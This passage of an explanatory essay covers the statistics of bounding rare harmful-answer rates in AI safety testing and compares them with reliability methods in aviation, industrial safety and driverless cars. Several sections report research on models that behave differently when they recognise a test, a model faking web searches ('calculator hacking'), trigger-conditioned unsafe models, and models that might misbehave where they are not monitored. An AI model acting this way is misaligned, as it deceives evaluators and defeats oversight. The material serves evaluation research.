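The bound also depends on the assumption of a beta-binomial model. If each family instead has a one-in-ten chance of behaving as a single trial, and otherwise consists of ten independent trials, the correlation is still 0.1 but the bound is 0.63%. An evaluator who reports an adjusted bound therefore has to state both the model and the correlation. On Kaur's reporting form, evaluators give both the exact bound on the original counts and a bound from a beta-binomial or similar model, and they may not use the effective sample size in the exact formula.

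A test with no harmful answers can't show how strongly answers within a family are correlated. If all 520 answers are harmless, every family has the same result, and the data can't show whether families would differ at a higher event rate. The evaluator can borrow a correlation estimate from a less safe model that gave some harmful answers to the same prompts, but the new model's harmful answers may cluster differently. The cautious alternative is to assume a correlation of 1 and report an upper bound of 5.6%.

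### Clustered errors and mixed models

The correction for clustering came to language-model evaluation from the social sciences, largely through Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends *clustered standard errors*, which use the observed scores and don't require one correlation for all clusters. For each cluster $c$, the evaluator adds up how far its scores lie above or below the overall average. If this total is $d_c$ and there are $n$ scores in all, then

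$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c d_c^2}.$$

When the scores in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, their differences from it add up instead of cancelling out, and the standard error grows.

Miller calculated clustered and naive standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the clustered error was 3.05 times the naive one, so the questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems translated into several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage. Because the effect of clustering varies this much between benchmarks, evaluators have to measure it each time.

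Clustered standard errors don't help when no events are observed. Every score then equals the average, so every term in the formula is zero and the interval has zero width, as it does under the normal approximation.

*Mixed models* describe the dependence explicitly. For the chatbot, an evaluator might write

$$\ln\frac{p_{fi}}{1-p_{fi}} = a + u_f + v_{fi},$$

where $p_{fi}$ is the event rate for prompt $i$ in family $f$, $a$ sets the overall level, $u_f$ is the family's effect and $v_{fi}$ is the prompt's own effect. The model estimates how much the effects vary, and uses this to judge how far the results extend to new families.

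The regression in the NIST report by Keller and colleagues is a mixed model of this kind. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, three methods gave similar estimates of each AI model's generalized accuracy, but the simple average had the largest margins of error, averaging repeated answers to each question gave smaller ones, and the mixed model gave the smallest. For accuracy on the benchmark's own questions alone, the simple average's margins of error were much larger than necessary.

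The statistical model also estimated the difficulty of each question. NIST reports that chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 AI models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for those models. On a safety test, the same method could show which families of requests cause most of the harmful answers, provided the test produces some. If it produces none, the estimated variation between families would come almost entirely from the statistical model's assumptions.

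### One answer per prompt, or many

Evaluators often sample several answers to each prompt, because this is easier than writing new prompts. Miller shows how much it helps. With $n$ independent questions and $K$ answers to each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{variance between questions} + \frac{\text{average variance within questions}}{K}\right).$$

Collecting more answers per question shrinks only the within-question part of the variance. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a second answer per question cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. Miller warns against pooling all $nK$ answers as if they were independent.

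Repeated answers are more useful for measuring how failures are spread across prompts than for estimating the average failure rate. Imagine two chatbots that each give harmful answers in 1% of trials. Chatbot A has a 1% failure rate on every prompt, while chatbot B always fails on one prompt in a hundred and never on the rest. A test with one answer per prompt estimates the average rate, which is the same for both. With 100 answers per prompt, A fails at least once on about 63% of prompts and B on 1%. An attacker who can retry prompts will therefore get harmful answers from A on far more of them.

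*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), a single-author preprint, tests four language models on about 225 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark. It compares three answers per prompt with 20 to 100, using fewer answers at higher temperatures, which make a model's choice of words more random. In a calibration run with 100 answers per prompt, one model failed in 5.5% of answers at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1. Repeated sampling also revealed prompts that the models sometimes refused and sometimes answered.

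Four models answered each prompt three times at temperature zero. Their average failure rate was 14.4%, but 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures. The worst model failed in 31.9% of its answers. If those answers had been independent, about 32% of its prompts would have had no failures. About two-thirds had none, close to the 68% expected if all three answers to a prompt always agreed. The second and third answers therefore added almost no information about that model's average failure rate.

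The average failure rate has the same expected value with three answers per prompt as with 100, so Broadwater's conclusion that shallow testing underestimates risk can't be true of that rate in general. However, the share of prompts with at least one failure grows with the number of answers. Reporting that a model "failed on 5% of prompts" therefore means little without the number of attempts per prompt.

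The Claude 2 model card reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal, but it doesn't report how many responses were more harmful. Kaur treats each prompt as one trial and calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. If each of the four prompts drew between one and five such responses, the observed rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%. The card also reports that the model failed in about half of its responses to one of these prompts, which is evidence of correlation, but a single prompt isn't enough to estimate how strong the correlation is.

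### Errors shared by every trial

When a single AI model judges all the answers, its errors affect the whole evaluation. Some evaluators ask the judge several times and combine the verdicts. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested this with 52,500 judgments in which seven models decided whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. In the half of their data where correct and incorrect answers were about equally common, verdicts on the same item had correlations between 0.50 and 0.93. Ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, and under their statistical model, more repetitions could not have raised that above two.

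Zhang and Martinez fitted a standard model that estimates a judge's error rates without human labels and ignores this correlation by assuming independent verdicts. In all 42 settings, its 95% intervals for how often the judge accepted wrong answers missed the value calculated from human labels. A beta-binomial version raised the coverage to 90% on the balanced data.

Adding different judges helps less than adding the same number of independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used nine models from seven families, but their errors overlapped so much that the panel provided about as much information as two independent judges.

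A systematic bias is worse, because adding trials doesn't shrink it. Suppose a judge misses 20% of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one. If 1% of the chatbot's answers are harmful, the judge will flag 0.8% of all answers on average. With 520 trials, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2% to 2%, which includes the true rate of 1%. With 520,000 trials, it runs from about 0.78% to 0.82% and excludes the true rate, because the extra trials only make the estimate of the judge's flag rate more precise.

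For the clean test of 520 prompts, the exact bound of 0.57% applies to answers that the judge would flag. If the judge catches 80% of harmful answers, the bound on the event rate itself is

$$\frac{0.57\%}{0.8} \approx 0.72\%.$$

This correction needs a reliable estimate of the miss rate. Suppose evaluators give the judge 100 answers that experts have labelled harmful, and it misses 20. The one-sided 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 27.7%, which raises the bound on the event rate to 0.79%. This result depends on two 95% bounds both holding, so its confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 90%.

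*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses the same exact method to limit how often a judge is wrong when it gives a verdict. The judge abstains when it is too uncertain, and a set of labelled examples determines the cutoff. The guarantee requires these examples to be independent and from the same distribution as the answers the judge will score. A safety evaluator would need to check separately how often the judge misses harmful answers, because overall accuracy can hide these misses. If 1% of answers are harmful, a judge that calls every answer harmless is right 99% of the time, but it will report no harmful answers from any system.

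## What if a system behaves differently in use than under test?

Suppose the 520 prompts are independent, the judge is accurate, and the evaluator fixed the number of trials in advance. The upper bound of 0.57% then holds for the pool the prompts were drawn from. But the public will use the chatbot in other ways, and the bound doesn't automatically apply to those uses.

For example, the chatbot might refuse every harmful request at the start of a conversation but comply with every one late in a long conversation. If only one request in 10,000 in the test pool comes late in a long conversation, the event rate under test is 0.01%, and the chatbot has a 95% chance of passing all 520 trials. If half of the harmful requests in use come late in long conversations, the event rate in use is 50%. The bound of 0.57% is still correct for the test distribution.

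Kaur argues more generally that harmful behaviour could be confined to situations that are extremely rare in testing but nearly universal in use. Observing no events in testing therefore places no upper limit on the event rate in use without a *linking assumption*, a statement about how far testing and use can differ. If the test pool contains no long conversations, even a million more trials from it won't reveal harmful behaviour that occurs only in long conversations.

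### Two linking assumptions

Let $Q(x)$ be the probability of situation $x$ in testing, $P(x)$ its probability in use, and $h(x)$ the chance of an event in that situation. The two event rates are

$$p_{\text{test}} = \sum_x Q(x)\,h(x), \qquad p_{\text{use}} = \sum_x P(x)\,h(x).$$

Assume for now that $h(x)$ is the same in testing and in use, so that only the mix of situations changes.

An evaluator might assume that no situation is more than $w$ times as common in use as in testing. Then $P(x) \le w\,Q(x)$ for every situation, and adding up gives

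$$p_{\text{use}} \le w\,p_{\text{test}}.$$

With $w = 10$, the chatbot's upper bound rises from 0.57% to 5.7%. The number of trials needed grows by about the same factor. To show that the rate in use is below 1%, the evaluator has to show that the rate in testing is below 0.1%, which takes 2,995 clean trials instead of 299. With 520 clean trials, there is no useful bound once $w$ reaches 175, and in the example with long conversations $w$ is 5,000.

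Alternatively, the evaluator might assume a limit on the *total variation distance*, $d$. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of situations. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no situations in common. The event rates can't differ by more than $d$, so

$$p_{\text{use}} \le p_{\text{test}} + d.$$

With $d = 0.2$, the chatbot's bound is about 20.6%. More trials cannot bring it below 20%, because a fifth of use could consist of situations that never occur in the test, and the formula allows for an event in each of them. To conclude from 520 clean trials that the rate in use is below 1%, the evaluator would need $d$ to be no more than about 0.004.

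### Can anyone know how large the difference is?

An evaluator can estimate $w$ and $d$ by sorting situations into categories. Suppose 90% of test prompts open a conversation and 10% come late in one, while in use the shares are 70% and 30%. Late prompts are three times as common in use, so $w$ is 3 and the bound is 1.7%. The total variation distance $d$ is 0.2, which gives a much weaker bound of 20.6%.

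These values are correct only if the prompts within each category are alike. If the late prompts in the test follow ten messages and those in use follow a hundred, finer categories would show a larger difference. Splitting a category can raise $w$ and $d$ but never lower them, so comparing categories gives only lower bounds on them, and a safety claim requires upper bounds. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) estimates $d$ from samples of tasks sorted into categories fixed beforehand. Turning this estimate into a limit on performance requires a further condition on how much results vary within a category.

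For some existing tests, even the minimum values of $d$ and $w$ are too high to give a useful bound. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations, so $d$ is at least 0.93 for those evaluations. The records it labelled as real make up about 94.6% of use and at most 1.1% of each test group, so $w$ is at least 86. If the chatbot's test prompts differed from real use by as much, its bound would be at least 49% under the assumption about $w$ and 94% under the assumption about $d$.

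That may be too pessimistic. GPT-5.2 relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions, and these features may not affect whether an answer is harmful. An evaluator could ignore them when comparing testing with use, but would have to justify doing so.

Kaur directly compared the wording of prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of adversarial prompts, with that of 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a similarity score based on shared words, benchmark prompts averaged 0.18 with each other and 0.057 with real queries. A neural network that compares meanings gave similar results, 0.19 and 0.055. The two benchmarks were also about as different from each other as from the real queries, so using both doesn't make an evaluation much more like real use.

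Similarity scores can't be converted into $w$ or $d$, so an evaluator can't use Kaur's measurement to work out how much to raise a bound. The measurement also covers only ordinary use. Most people don't ask chatbots for harmful things, so a benchmark of harmful requests ought to look different from their queries. The benchmark might still resemble what real attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check it against.

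### How wrong an estimate can be

Without a linking assumption, some error is unavoidable. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a single-author preprint, calculates a minimum for it by comparing two imaginary models. One is safe. The other behaves identically except when a *trigger* is present, which can be any feature of a situation that brings out the harmful behaviour. Let the trigger have probability $\varepsilon$ in testing and $\delta$ in use, and let $L$ be the difference in average harm between situations with the trigger and those without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator draws $m$ samples from the test distribution and estimates the average harm in use. For at least one of the two models, the expected error of the estimate is at least

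$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

In the example with long conversations, the trigger has a probability of 0.0001 in testing and 0.5 in use. The unsafe chatbot always gives a harmful answer when the trigger is present and never does otherwise, so $L = 1$. With 1,000 samples, the minimum error is

$$\frac{0.5}{4} \times 0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.11,$$

or 11 percentage points.

The reason is that 1,000 samples have a 90% chance of including no long conversation. In that case both chatbots produce the same results, so the evaluator must give both the same estimate, although their event rates in use are 0 and 50%. An estimate of 25% is wrong by 25 points for both, and any other estimate is wrong by more for one of them. This argument gives a minimum error of about 0.23, twice Srivastava's figure. Srivastava's proof is looser because it counts an error only when the estimate is closer to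 the wrong chatbot's rate, and then counts only half the difference between the rates.

The theorem describes the worst case over possible models, and Srivastava warns that it doesn't imply that typical trained models behave like the unsafe one. The theorem also assumes that the evaluator samples only from the test distribution and has no access to real use. An evaluator who knows that long conversations are common in use could test them directly and would find the unsafe chatbot almost at once.

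### Why the event rate can change

The mix of users may differ from what the evaluator expected. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow. A driver in a snowy region encounters snow on nearly every trip. A bound that is correct for the average driver can be far too low for that driver, and a developer who reports only the average won't see the problem.

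Developers may also change the model, its instructions or its tools. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical medical systems built on the same model. One gives the user the model's first answer to a question about drug interactions. The other requires the model to ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies first. A test of the model alone can't distinguish the two systems. In the paper's experiment with 180 transcripts, instructions to help users check answers raised one model's score for doing so to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a safeguard will work as well on a new model as it did on the old one.

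Users adapt too. Suppose one wording in 100,000 gets a harmful answer from the chatbot, both in the test pool and in use. A test with 520 prompts has only a 0.5% chance of including that wording. If someone posts it online and one harmful request in 100 then uses it, the event rate rises from 0.001% to 1%, although the chatbot hasn't changed. For that wording, $w$ rises from 1 to 1,000. People spread the wording because it works, so an evaluator who measured $w$ before the release would not have predicted this increase.

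A model may also respond to signs that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found that 12 language models could all distinguish tests from real use better than chance when asked, and that newer models from the large commercial developers were better at it than their predecessors. Being able to recognise a test doesn't mean that a model acts differently in one, and where behaviour does change, the direction varies:

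- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports a small and tentative experiment in which telling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark reduced its cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The previous version hardly changed.
- Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen in which six models respected warnings less often in a safety test than in roughly comparable real use. They did worst when they wrongly inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions.

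A test can therefore make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is. Neither linking assumption helps if the behaviour depends on signs that appear in every test and never in use, because $w$ is then infinite and $d$ is 1. The evaluator then needs an assumption about the size of the effect. If recognising a test lowers the event rate by at most a factor of five, the chatbot's bound rises fivefold, to 2.9%.

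Developers rarely publish an estimate of that effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic linked the model's internal recognition of a test to a choice it made. According to cheema, Anthropic's system card gives little or no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers can't correct the audit results without that information. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would be unreliable.

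### Testing on real conversations

Taking test cases from real use is the most direct way to make testing resemble use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after a user message, had a new model write the next reply, and used another model to check that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used the share of replies showing each kind to forecast its rate after release. After the release, they ran the same checks on the new model's real conversations and compared the results with the forecasts.

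Across three releases, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by at least half from one model to the next, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, and did better than that assumption mainly where rates had changed substantially.

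The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own period of use, so that the mix of conversations matched real use. The large errors mostly remained, which suggests that they came from differences between the simulated set-up and the real one. With a perfect copy of the real set-up, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

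Tools are the hardest part of the set-up to copy, since a coding agent may read and change hundreds of files. In a further test on coding work inside OpenAI, a language model simulated the tools' replies. When the simulator had the original conversation, the matching version of the code, records of similar tool calls and other aids, a second model could no longer tell simulated runs from real ones better than chance.

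If the chatbot's 520 prompts had been a random sample from current use, the bound of 0.57% would apply directly to that use for as long as the mix of users and the set-up stayed the same. But few ordinary prompts ask for anything harmful. If one in 1,000 does, a random sample of 520 would contain about 0.5 such requests on average. Finding no harmful answers in that sample would show that they are rare in ordinary use, but would provide almost no evidence about how the chatbot responds to people who ask for them.

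Even much larger samples would probably miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The simulation also generates only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how users would adapt to the new model. Only developers have the private data, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that outsiders can also use. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the forecasts were still accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones.

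### Reweighting the test

An evaluator who knows how testing and use differ can correct for the difference by giving each category of prompts its share in use. Return to the test in which 468 prompts open a conversation and 52 come late in one, while late prompts make up 30% of use. If the chatbot gave three harmful answers, all to late prompts, its raw event rate would be 3 in 520, or 0.58%. The reweighted rate is

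$$0.7 \times \frac{0}{468} + 0.3 \times \frac{3}{52} \approx 1.7\%.$$

When no answers are harmful, reweighting leaves the estimate at zero, so the evaluator has to look at the bound. The highest rate of harmful answers in use that is consistent with a clean test occurs if the chatbot fails only on late prompts. With 52 clean trials, the bound for late prompts is 5.6%. Late prompts make up 30% of use, so the bound for use is 1.7%, the same as multiplying by $w$ gives. To get a tighter bound, the evaluator has to change the test. If the 520 prompts had been split in proportion to use, with 364 opening a conversation and 156 coming late in one, the bound would have been 0.57%.

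The same correction lets evaluators test dangerous situations more often than they occur in use. For rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which a failure is likely, then reducing their weight in the estimate. The method requires accurate figures for each category's share of use, and it can't correct for a category that the test left out.

### Monitoring after release

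Monitoring tests the system in actual use. If reviewers check 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no harmful answer, the 95% upper bound on the share of conversations with a harmful answer in that period is 0.03%. This bound needs no assumption linking test results to behavior in use, because the sample reflects the real users, tools and instructions, and any change in the model's behavior when cues indicate that it is not being tested.

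Applying the result to the following month assumes that the rate of misbehaviour does not rise. In Williams and colleagues' data, the typical rate varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models, but OpenAI updated the models' instructions during the same periods, so the cause is unclear. An average over several months can hide a recent rise. Dividing the 10,000 conversations into four weekly samples would reveal a large rise sooner, but would loosen the bound for each week to about 0.12%.

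Monitoring also detects a harmful answer only after a user has received it, so it is a poor substitute for testing when a single event would be a disaster. It misses events that reviewers don't recognise, too. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has warned that models may know more about how people monitor them than researchers believe. If so, a model might misbehave where it isn't monitored, and a random sample of the monitored conversations would not include those cases.

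### When evidence expires

A test result applies to the system version and conditions tested. If a developer gives the chatbot access to the web, the old result still describes the chatbot without web access, but fewer people may now be using that version. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes that institutions that use AI to make decisions about people state in advance what they will do if the evidence no longer supports a claim. They might narrow the permitted use, collect more evidence or withdraw the claim. The chatbot's developer could keep the 0.57% bound for conversations without web access and run a new test for conversations with it.

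If a developer can show that an update changes the outcome on no more than 1% of prompts, the bound rises only from 0.57% to about 1.6%. But showing this takes 299 prompts on which the old and new versions have the same outcome. If the new version gives no harmful answers to those prompts, they alone are enough to show that its event rate is below 1%.

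## How do other safety-critical industries deal with the same limits?

Engineers who approve aircraft, chemical plants and driverless cars also have to make claims about failures too rare to show up in a test. They count hours or miles instead of prompts, but the mathematics is the same. By the rule of three, if a system runs for $T$ hours without a failure and its failure rate is constant, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about $3/T$ failures per hour.

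### Three billion hours

The best-known requirement in civil aviation is that a critical system must fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites an estimate that, in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, a system that just meets this requirement has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini don't consider the requirement unreasonable, because an aircraft has many such systems.

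To rule out a failure rate above one per billion hours with 95% confidence, testers need three billion hours of operation without a failure. That would take one copy of the system about 342,000 years, or 10,000 copies running at the same time about 34 years.

Butler and Finelli, both then at NASA, published similar calculations in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example is stricter, with a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. A system that reliable would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a first failure to 114 years, but these systems are so expensive that manufacturers can rarely test more than ten.

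Butler and Finelli also asked whether finding and fixing bugs could shorten the test. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to the failure rates measured after successive repairs and extrapolates it. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. The fitted curve drops by a factor of about four with each repair, so it meets the aviation requirement after 23 repairs. But the remaining bugs get rarer, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. There is also little reason to trust the curve that far out, because its value at the sixth repair is already only a third of the measured rate, and the requirement is eleven orders of magnitude lower. Developers who patch a chatbot after each successful attack can expect similarly diminishing returns.

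The length of a test also depends on how often the system receives an input. A flight-control computer reads at least ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in ten hours. Butler and Finelli calculate an expected test time of 16 days for a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to process it. Language models are closer to this case, because a developer can run thousands of conversations at once. Computing time is therefore less of an obstacle than finding enough different prompts and scoring the answers reliably.

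Butler and Finelli conclude that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software. Running several versions side by side doesn't solve the problem, because no feasible experiment can show that the versions fail independently at the low rates required.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian reasoning. Suppose an observer knows so little about a system that every failure rate $\lambda$ seems equally plausible. At any given rate, the chance of running for $t$ hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda t}$. After $t_0$ hours without one, the plausibility of each rate is therefore proportional to $e^{-\lambda t_0}$, and multiplying by $t_0$ makes the total probability 1. Averaging the chance of lasting another $t$ hours over all the rates gives

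$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\; t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

When $t = t_0$, this probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one, but only a 0.1% chance of running for another million. For an even chance of a billion more hours without a failure, the observer must already have seen the system run for a billion without one.

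On the same assumption, the chatbot with 520 harmless answers has about an even chance that its next 520 will all be harmless, and a 0.05% chance that its next million will be.

The result depends on the prior. If the observer begins with a density proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, which favours low rates, the even chance becomes 71%. Littlewood and Strigini accept that how to represent ignorance is debatable, but that debate doesn't close a gap of several orders of magnitude. An observer who requires a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing.

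In the newsletter article *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier work and found its basic message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the doubt had shifted to whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the *oracle*, the method that decides whether an output is correct. AI evaluators have the same problem with their judges. Littlewood and Strigini also explained that the lowest failure probability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on the evidence that engineers can collect about it. They denied having set a universal limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, which other writers had often attributed to them.

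### Proven in use

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, allows a company that wants to reuse software to count its years of operation in other plants as evidence that it is *proven in use*. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the failure-free hours that an annex to the standard gives for each level. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives figures one-tenth as large. The table shows both sets of figures for systems that operate continuously, at 95% confidence.

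| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours in the standard's annex | Hours in Ladkin and Littlewood |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 3 million | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 30 million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 300 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 3 billion | 300 million |

The figures differ because each level covers a tenfold range of failure rates. The annex gives enough hours to exclude any rate above the bottom of the range, while Ladkin and Littlewood exclude only rates above the top, which is enough for a system to qualify for the level. Even their 300,000 hours for SIL 1 would take one machine 34 years, or a hundred machines four months.

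The hours count only under strict conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood describe most of them, and *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter on the same problem, adds the rule about versions:

- The software stayed the same throughout, with no updates.
- The *operational profile*, the mix of inputs and conditions that the system meets, is the same in the record as in the planned use.
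- The people keeping the record detected every failure.
- Each run starts from a known state, so that earlier runs can't affect it.

The operational profile is what AI evaluators would call the deployment distribution. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the old and new profiles be identical, because a single new input can cause failure. For example, an input that never appeared in the record might put the software into a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its job. Conditions that nobody thought to record can matter too. One developer assured assessors that its software didn't depend on GPS signals, but when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working.

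IEC 61508 is more lenient. According to Omron, a maker of industrial controls, the standard requires earlier conditions of use to be "the same as, or sufficiently close to" the new ones. Mathematically, the two usage profiles can differ if an assessor can put an upper bound on how much more common any input is in the new use, but "sufficiently close" doesn't specify such a bound.

Language models rarely build up a record that meets these conditions. Developers keep updating the models and their instructions, users keep finding new things to ask, and no judge catches every harmful answer.

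The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. According to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, the next should appear in early 2027. Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3* lists new explanations and examples for the annex on "proven in use". Alexeev (2025) writes that the new edition also makes some provision for non-deterministic algorithms, but that it is still an open question how much statistical testing they need.

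### Can software fail at random?

Daniels and Tudor think this use of statistics is wrong for most software. Mechanical parts corrode and wear out, but software doesn't. They object most to the assumption that a program has the same probability of success every time it runs. One of their examples is a program that mishandles 29 February. If someone starts it on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure, then fail on 29 February 2020.

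Ladkin and Littlewood agree that a program which fails on certain inputs will always fail on them. In their account, the randomness comes from the inputs, and the failure probability is the chance that the next input is one on which the program fails. This probability can take any value between 0 and 1, even though the program is deterministic.

Littlewood had already argued about this with Tudor on a mailing list. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Littlewood (2015) agreed with Tudor that the environment is random and the software is not. Tudor still denied that software could have a "reliability", so Littlewood suggested speaking of the reliability of software in its environment.

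Littlewood and Strigini (2022) reply to the leap-year example in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*. They write that failing to sample the relevant dates is a textbook mistake, not a reason to give up statistical evidence. The arithmetic partly supports them. After 35,040 hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about one failure in 11,700 hours. The program's long-run rate is about one failure in 35,000 hours, which is within the bound. Daniels and Tudor write that the clean record would have given high confidence in the program's correctness, but the bound doesn't justify that confidence.

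The problem in their example gets worse if 1,000 copies run over the same four years. Adding up the hours would give a bound of one failure in 11.7 million hours, yet all 1,000 copies would fail on the same day. Running 1,000 copies provides no more evidence about a fault that depends on the date than running one.

Littlewood and Strigini also point to systems for which the assumptions are reasonable. A nuclear reactor's protection system may go a year between demands, so one outcome is unlikely to affect the next. The software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was allowed to fail once in 1,000 demands because the plant had other protection, including a hard-wired system. Engineers eventually used statistical testing to show that the software met this limit. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 demands without a failure. Daniels and Tudor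 accept that the assumption may hold for a simple safety interlock with no stored state. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how often real software satisfies the assumptions.

A chatbot satisfies them better than much ordinary software. If its output is partly random, the same prompt can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. Each new conversation also starts from the same state, unless the system keeps a memory of earlier ones, as an agent that saves notes between tasks does.

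Daniels and Tudor argue that aviation can manage without such statistics, citing nearly 30 years of experience with the software standard DO-178B and its successor. These standards prescribe how developers write and check software but don't assign it a failure rate. About 27,000 commercial jets were in service when they wrote, and they report no accident that destroyed a passenger aircraft because software developed to these standards failed to implement its requirements.

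Littlewood and Strigini find the record extraordinarily impressive, but reply that any inference from it is itself statistical. The record also became available only after massive use, while regulators need evidence about a new aircraft before it flies. Their 1993 paper gives a rough guide. If a development method has met its goal in all $n$ projects so far, an observer who began in ignorance should put the probability that the next project will meet its goal at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After 20 successes this is about 95%, which still leaves a substantial chance of missing the goal. For a language model developer that has built five safe models, the probability that the sixth is safe would be 86%, provided it is similar to the others.

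The aviation record also leaves out accidents in which the software did what its requirements specified. Daniels and Tudor acknowledge that this happened in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and they regard requirements as the weak point of aviation software.

### Miles without a death

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same formula to driverless cars. The death rate on American roads was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a lower one, a developer needs

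$$\frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Even cars with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of getting through the test. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and ten deaths raise it to nearly 1.6 billion.

A much shorter record can be enough to compare rates of less serious crashes, which are more common. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* discusses a 2024 study by Kusano and colleagues of 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. Humans driving that distance at the average death rate would have about a 93% chance of causing no deaths, so the distance is far too short to compare death rates. But if human drivers had a certain kind of crash twice every million miles, they would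 have about 14 in the same distance, and a driverless fleet with seven or fewer would have a significantly lower rate.

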